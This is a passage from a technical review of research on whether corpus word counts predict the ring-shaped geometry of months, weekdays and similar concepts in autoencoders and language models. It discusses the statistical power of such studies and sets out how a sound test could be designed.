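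*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* gives separate evidence that limited dimension favours structure shared by many words. Its main experiments use autoencoders, which are networks trained to compress an input and then rebuild it. Each input was a list of 10,000 ones and zeros recording which words appeared in a passage of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia. In an autoencoder that compressed this list to 1,000 numbers, the months formed a circle, and "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they appear with. A mention of December therefore helps the network rebuild "Christmas".

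The researchers also used artificial data with twelve features that were correlated in a circle, like the months, and varied the number of dimensions:

| Dimensions | Arrangement of the twelve features |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer than 6 | The circular structure of the correlations |
| 6 to 10 | Pairs pointing in opposite directions |
| 12 | A separate direction for each feature, with no circle |

The pairs are possible because the network sets negative outputs to zero. When one feature of a pair is active, it pushes the other feature's output below zero, so that output becomes zero.

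Sharing directions also lets the vectors be shorter. To rebuild twelve features separately, each needs a vector of length about 1, for a total squared length of about 12. Projecting all twelve onto a shared plane needs a total of only 2. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the shared plane. In the Wikipedia autoencoders, related words formed clear clusters with 200 dimensions and weaker ones with 800, but adding weight decay at 800 brought the clusters back.

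The paper did not vary word frequency experimentally. Its artificial data treats all twelve features alike, and its Wikipedia data keeps the text's natural frequencies. The paper reports that in one 800-dimensional autoencoder, a purely linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed the non-linear step. It also compares the months with the first ten Roman numerals, which are rarer. According to the main text, the months lost their ordered structure at a smaller number of dimensions, but according to a caption in the appendix, they kept it longer. Either way, the comparison could not isolate frequency, because the two groups also differ in how their words are correlated.

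Frequency should affect these autoencoders more directly than M*. They learn from covariances, P_ij − P_i P_j, which lack the normalisation in M*. If December becomes twice as common in the same contexts, M* stays the same, but December's covariance with every other month roughly doubles. Frequency could therefore distort a circle in an autoencoder even where the corresponding circle in word embeddings would stay round.

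An earlier study, *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), varied how often features were active in small networks. When all features were equally common and independent, they formed regular geometric shapes. As the frequencies became more unequal, the shapes deformed smoothly up to a critical point and then changed abruptly into different ones. Unequal frequency can thus distort an arrangement of features, but those shapes arise because the network keeps unrelated features apart, whereas the circle of months arises because neighbouring months occur together.

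## Can the size of the deviations be predicted from corpus statistics?

Corpus statistics can only partly predict the size of the deviations. Word counts predict the average shape of a ring well and roughly predict its overall asymmetry. But no one seems to have tested whether they can predict how far a single word, such as "Saturday", lies from its ideal position.

### The average shape

Karkada and colleagues fit the exponential kernel to the months' entries in M* and calculate the ring from the fitted curve. The parameter s, which sets how quickly the association fades, determines the relative size of every circle. For twelve months and s = 0.5, the second through fifth circles have radii of 58, 42, 35 and 31 percent of the first. The researchers report that the fitted kernels appear to correctly predict the relative sizes for both months and years.

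They report the same for the wavenumbers, which measure how many turns each wave completes. This is a weak test for months, because every wave on a closed cycle completes a whole number of turns. For years, the wavenumbers depend on the counts. The strongest wave completes 0.91 of a turn over the whole period if s = 0.1, but only 0.65 if s = 1, so a badly fitted kernel would put the bends of the curve in the wrong places.

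The predictions usually get the absolute size of the ring wrong because they are computed from M* rather than from its matrix absolute value, |M*|, in which the negative eigenvalues become positive. For example, suppose a vocabulary has only two words, A and B, and the entries in M* are 0 for each word with itself and 1 for A with B. The eigenvalues are 1 and −1. Making both positive gives a Gram matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so the vector for A has a length of 1, although A's own entry in M* is 0. If the entry for A with B were 0.5, A's squared length would be 0.5.

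The length of a month's vector therefore depends on the month's links to other words, and calculating it exactly requires the whole 25,000 by 25,000 table. The relative sizes can still be correct because the months' block of |M*| is also close to circulant and follows an exponential curve.

Even |M*| determines the shape only under an assumption about how training starts. We can stretch all the centre vectors along one axis and shrink the context vectors along the same axis to compensate, without changing any inner product between the two sets. Karkada and colleagues rule this out by starting the context vectors as a rotated copy of the centre vectors, a balance that training preserves. A large imbalance at the start could produce an oval ring from symmetric counts.

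The kernel also doesn't capture the table's diagonal, which affects the circles' relative sizes. With s = 0.5, the exponential curve gives a diagonal of about 1.04. If the real diagonal were 0.3 higher, the first circle would be 1.51 times as large as the second, instead of 1.71 times.

There is some evidence that these predictions carry over to language models. Karkada and colleagues' curves, fitted to Wikipedia, resemble the rings in Gemma 2 2B, which Google trained on different text. For stars and constellations, Storan and colleagues compared kernels, which give the association between two objects at each angular distance. The kernel from their four stargazing guides had a correlation of 0.95 with the kernel in Mistral Large 2's activations, compared with 0.18 for the kernel from text8. However, they had chosen the guides because co-occurrence in them matched distance in the sky, which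 favours a kernel of the right general form.

For ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, they estimated the kernel from the model's own Gram matrix rather than from a corpus, then checked whether a symmetric arrangement with that kernel matched the model's vectors. The average cosine of 0.91 shows that the vectors are nearly symmetric, but it does not show that chord counts predict their shape.

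### The overall amount of asymmetry

Storan and colleagues' R² measures how much of the variation in M* remains after averaging over all pairs the same distance apart:

R² = Σ_c n_c (m_c − m)² / Σ_ij (M*_ij − m)²

where m_c is the average at distance c, n_c is the number of entries at that distance, and m is the average of the whole table. Even a table of random noise would have an R² of about 0.08 for twelve months and 0.11 for seven days, because the averages partly fit the noise.

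R² also depends on how steeply the kernel falls with distance. In the invented week from the first section, raising the entry for Saturday and Sunday from 0.6 to 0.8 gives an R² of 0.98. If the kernel's values at different distances were half as far apart, the same increase of 0.2 would give an R² of 0.93. Two tables can therefore depart equally from symmetry but have different values of R², so we need the departures themselves to predict the size of a distortion.

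Some of those departures are sampling error. Storan and colleagues estimated its effect on the months' eigenvalues with a bootstrap, which creates new versions of a corpus by resampling it. They cut text8 into 40 consecutive segments of about 425,000 tokens each. They then drew 40 segments at random with replacement and recalculated the eigenvalues, repeating this step 300 times. Drawing whole segments keeps repeated mentions in the same article together, so the estimate allows for clustering.

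We can test whether a ring's two eigenvalues really differ by comparing them with those from simulated corpora that are symmetric except for noise. A bootstrap alone isn't enough, because noise almost always separates equal eigenvalues. The larger one would exceed the smaller in practically every resample even if the true statistics were symmetric.

Storan and colleagues' simulation of the stargazing guides is a comparison of this kind. The guides contain 131,000 tokens and mention 39 objects often enough to count. From the fitted kernel's value C for each pair, the researchers calculated how much more often than chance the two objects should co-occur:

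ratio = (2 + C) / (2 − C)

They multiplied this ratio by the number of co-occurrences expected by chance to get the expected count for each pair. For every pair, they then drew a random count from a Poisson distribution, which describes how many times independent events occur when their average rate is known. They calculated new vectors from these counts and compared them with the true positions on the sky. To simulate a corpus of a different size, they multiplied all the expected counts by the same factor, from 0.25 to 128, and made 1,000 corpora for each factor.

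At the guides' actual size, the middle 90 percent of simulated corpora had average cosines between 0.27 and 0.56. The real guides' average cosine was 0.55, higher than in about 93 percent of the simulations. Matching Mistral Large 2 took 32 to 64 times as much text, or roughly 4 to 8 million tokens.

Sampling noise is therefore enough to explain why the guides' structure is weaker than the model's. But the range is wide enough that a corpus with some real asymmetry could also have scored 0.55. The simulation probably understates the noise, because its Poisson counts don't include clustering. The comparison also slightly favors Mistral, because the researchers searched its first four components for the best three-dimensional match but used the guides' first three without a search. The equivalent corpus may therefore be less than 32 to 64 times as large.

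Storan and colleagues did not run this simulation for the calendar months, but a rough estimate is possible. An R² of 0.87 and the eigenvalues they report imply that a typical entry in the months' table differs from the average for its distance by about 0.1. For two months with 3,000 mentions each, the sampling error in their entry is about 0.07 if they co-occur five times as often as chance, and about 0.03 if they co-occur ten times as often as chance. Sampling error would then account for about half of the squared deviations in the first case and a tenth in the second. Clustering would raise both shares.

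Storan and colleagues found evidence in Bach chorales that some departures from symmetry are real. They randomly split the 371 chorales into two halves ten times, each time using the chord co-occurrence table from one half to predict the chord vectors calculated from the other. The original table has 300 independent entries, while the version that is symmetric under transposition and inversion has 19. If the departures from symmetry were only noise, averaging them away should have improved the predictions. But the original table did slightly better than any of the symmetric versions, so some of the asymmetry must repeat from one half to the other.

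With less data, the symmetric table was better. It reached an average cosine of 0.892 after 12 chorales, while the original table needed about 50 to match it. The results suggest using the symmetric table when counts are small and the original when there is enough text to measure the asymmetries. However, both halves of the experiment consist of counts, so they do not show that a trained model would reproduce the asymmetries.

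The amount of asymmetry also varies between models. For 188 objects in the sky, Storan and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in each model's Gram matrix depends only on angular distance. The share was 58 percent in Qwen3-235B, 49 percent in Mistral Large 2 and 7 percent in GPT-OSS-120B. The models differ in both training data and design, so we can't tell which explains the different shares. But a prediction based on one public corpus could not be right for all three models.

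Du and colleagues did not compare their symmetry score for the days with a value calculated from the model's training text, so the score does not test prediction either.

### Each word's own displacement

Two searches of the research literature found no study that predicts an individual word's radius or angle from corpus counts. Such a study may exist, because the searches did not cover older word-embedding research separately or name particular open models such as Pythia and OLMo. To be useful, a prediction from counts would have to match the measured gaps between words more closely than a perfectly even ring does. For the seven gaps in Llama-3.1-8B, the range reported by Gupta and colleagues implies that an even ring has a root mean square error between 4.2 and 7.3 degrees.

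Predicting the deviations is mathematically feasible, because a computer can calculate the eigenvectors of any co-occurrence table and the position of every word. Karkada and colleagues did this for the 48 contiguous US states, which are too irregularly placed for their formulas. They assumed that a pair's entry in M* was 10 exp(−distance/20), using the distance between the states' centres. The patterns they calculated looked similar to those in real models. But the irregularity came from the states' locations rather than from word counts, and the researchers chose the values 10 and 20 by eye.

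Researchers can also obtain the right counts for some models, such as Pythia and OLMo, whose developers have released the training text. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) paired Pythia models with counts from their training corpus, The Pile, and models of four different designs with counts from OpenWebText. The counts came from infini-gram, a tool that looks up how often a given sequence of words occurs in a very large corpus. The paper compared the models' predicted probabilities for words with probabilities based on sequences of one to five words, but did not examine the geometry of the vectors. Predicting radii and angles would also require counts of how often two words occur near each other with any other words in between.

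*Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) took a similar approach to predicting how models learn individual tokens. It fit a linear regression to a million examples using six features of the text, including the token's log frequency. Some of these features overlap. For example, log frequency had a correlation of 0.63 with the log probability of a token given the previous four, so the paper removed the part of that log probability that frequency explained.

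The same regression would be meaningless for the days of the week, because six features and a constant give seven adjustable numbers, which is enough to fit seven days perfectly even if no feature has any effect.

### How much can seven days show?

With so few words, even a simple correlation must be strong to be statistically significant. At the usual 5 percent level, the correlation between log frequency and radius must exceed about 0.75 for the seven days or 0.58 for the twelve months. The table shows roughly how likely a study is to find a significant result for different true correlations, assuming the words are independent.

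| True correlation | Chance of detection, seven days | Chance of detection, twelve months | Words needed for an 80% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 10% | 15% | 85 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 40% | 29 |
| 0.7 | 45% | 75% | 13 |

With only the seven days of the week as data points, a positive correlation must be at least 0.75 to be significant. A study that finds no significant correlation is therefore weak evidence against a frequency effect, and a study that finds one probably overestimates the effect. If the true correlation is 0.5, any significant positive estimate will be at least 50% too high.

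The number of possible comparisons makes this worse. A researcher can measure radii or gaps in any of 32 layers with many different prompts. If there is no effect, 20 independent comparisons have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one significant result. Neighbouring layers are similar, so testing 20 layers amounts to fewer than 20 independent comparisons, but choosing the layer with the strongest correlation would still be misleading.

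Neighbouring words are not independent either. If Saturday and Sunday are both common and both displaced, they provide less evidence than two unrelated words would. Shuffling the seven frequencies among the days gives 5,040 orders, but most separate the two weekend frequencies and so make the pattern less smooth than the real one. A stricter test keeps neighbours together by rotating the frequencies around the week, or reversing their order and then rotating them. A single ring of days has only 14 such arrangements, so the p-value can't fall below 1/14, or about 7 percent, and the test can never reach the 5 percent level. With twelve months, the smallest possible p-value is 1/24, or about 4 percent.

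### What would a sound test look like?

In a sound test, researchers would choose a model with public training data and fix their prediction, the layer, the prompts and the size of the counting window before looking at the ring. The window size matters because the eigenvalues depend on it. In the Bach chorales, changing it altered the eigenvalues noticeably but left the angles between chords much the same.

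The test should then compare three predictions for each word's radius and angle:

- **An even ring.** The table is exactly symmetric, and all deviations are zero.
- **A ring from the full co-occurrence table.** This uses |M*| with all its irregularities, including any effects of holidays or weekends.
- **The same ring with a frequency effect added.** The perturbation formulas turn a proposed mechanism, such as longer vectors for common words, into specific changes in radius and angle.

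If the full table predicts the positions better than an even ring does, corpus statistics can predict at least some of the deviations. That would not show that frequency matters, because unequal frequencies alone leave M* unchanged. Evidence for a frequency effect would require the predictions to improve further when the frequency term is added.

Researchers should estimate the strength of the frequency term from different words than the ones they test. For example, they could fit it to the months in several languages and then predict the months in another. A simple score is 1 minus the ratio of the prediction's total squared error to that of an even ring. A perfect prediction would score 1, and one as accurate as the even ring would score 0. A negative score would mean that the counts made the prediction worse.

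Shuffling can show whether a positive score could be due to chance, if researchers shuffle the right thing. Shuffling the names of the months, as Storan and colleagues did, tests only their order. To test for a frequency effect, researchers should leave the months in order and reassign only their frequencies. The rotations described above would be the stricter version of this test.

Researchers should count and test words such as "may" only in their calendar sense. They can also compare languages. The German name for May, "Mai", is not also a common verb, so an effect that appears in English but not in German probably comes from the English verb.

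Pooling languages is also the best way to get enough data. The seven gaps in a ring of days add up to 360 degrees, so only six are independent. Five languages would therefore provide 30 independent gaps, about enough to detect a correlation of 0.5 if the languages were independent. They are not fully independent, because many cultures share weekends and holidays, and a multilingual model may represent translations of the same word in similar ways. More than five languages would probably be needed, preferably with different patterns of word frequency.

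Adding models trained on the same text helps much less, because they share the same word frequencies. Suppose we measure the displacements of the seven days in each of ten models, and a day's displacement has a correlation of 0.8 between any two models. The 70 measurements then carry about as much information as nine independent ones. Models trained from different random starting values still help separate repeatable displacements from chance variation.

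Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, overlap even more. They should not count as separate observations, but they can show when a displacement develops. If a frequency effect arises because common words get more weight in training and are learned faster, it should be strongest early on and shrink as rarer words catch up. If the model's predictions depend on the frequency information, the displacement should remain at the end of training.
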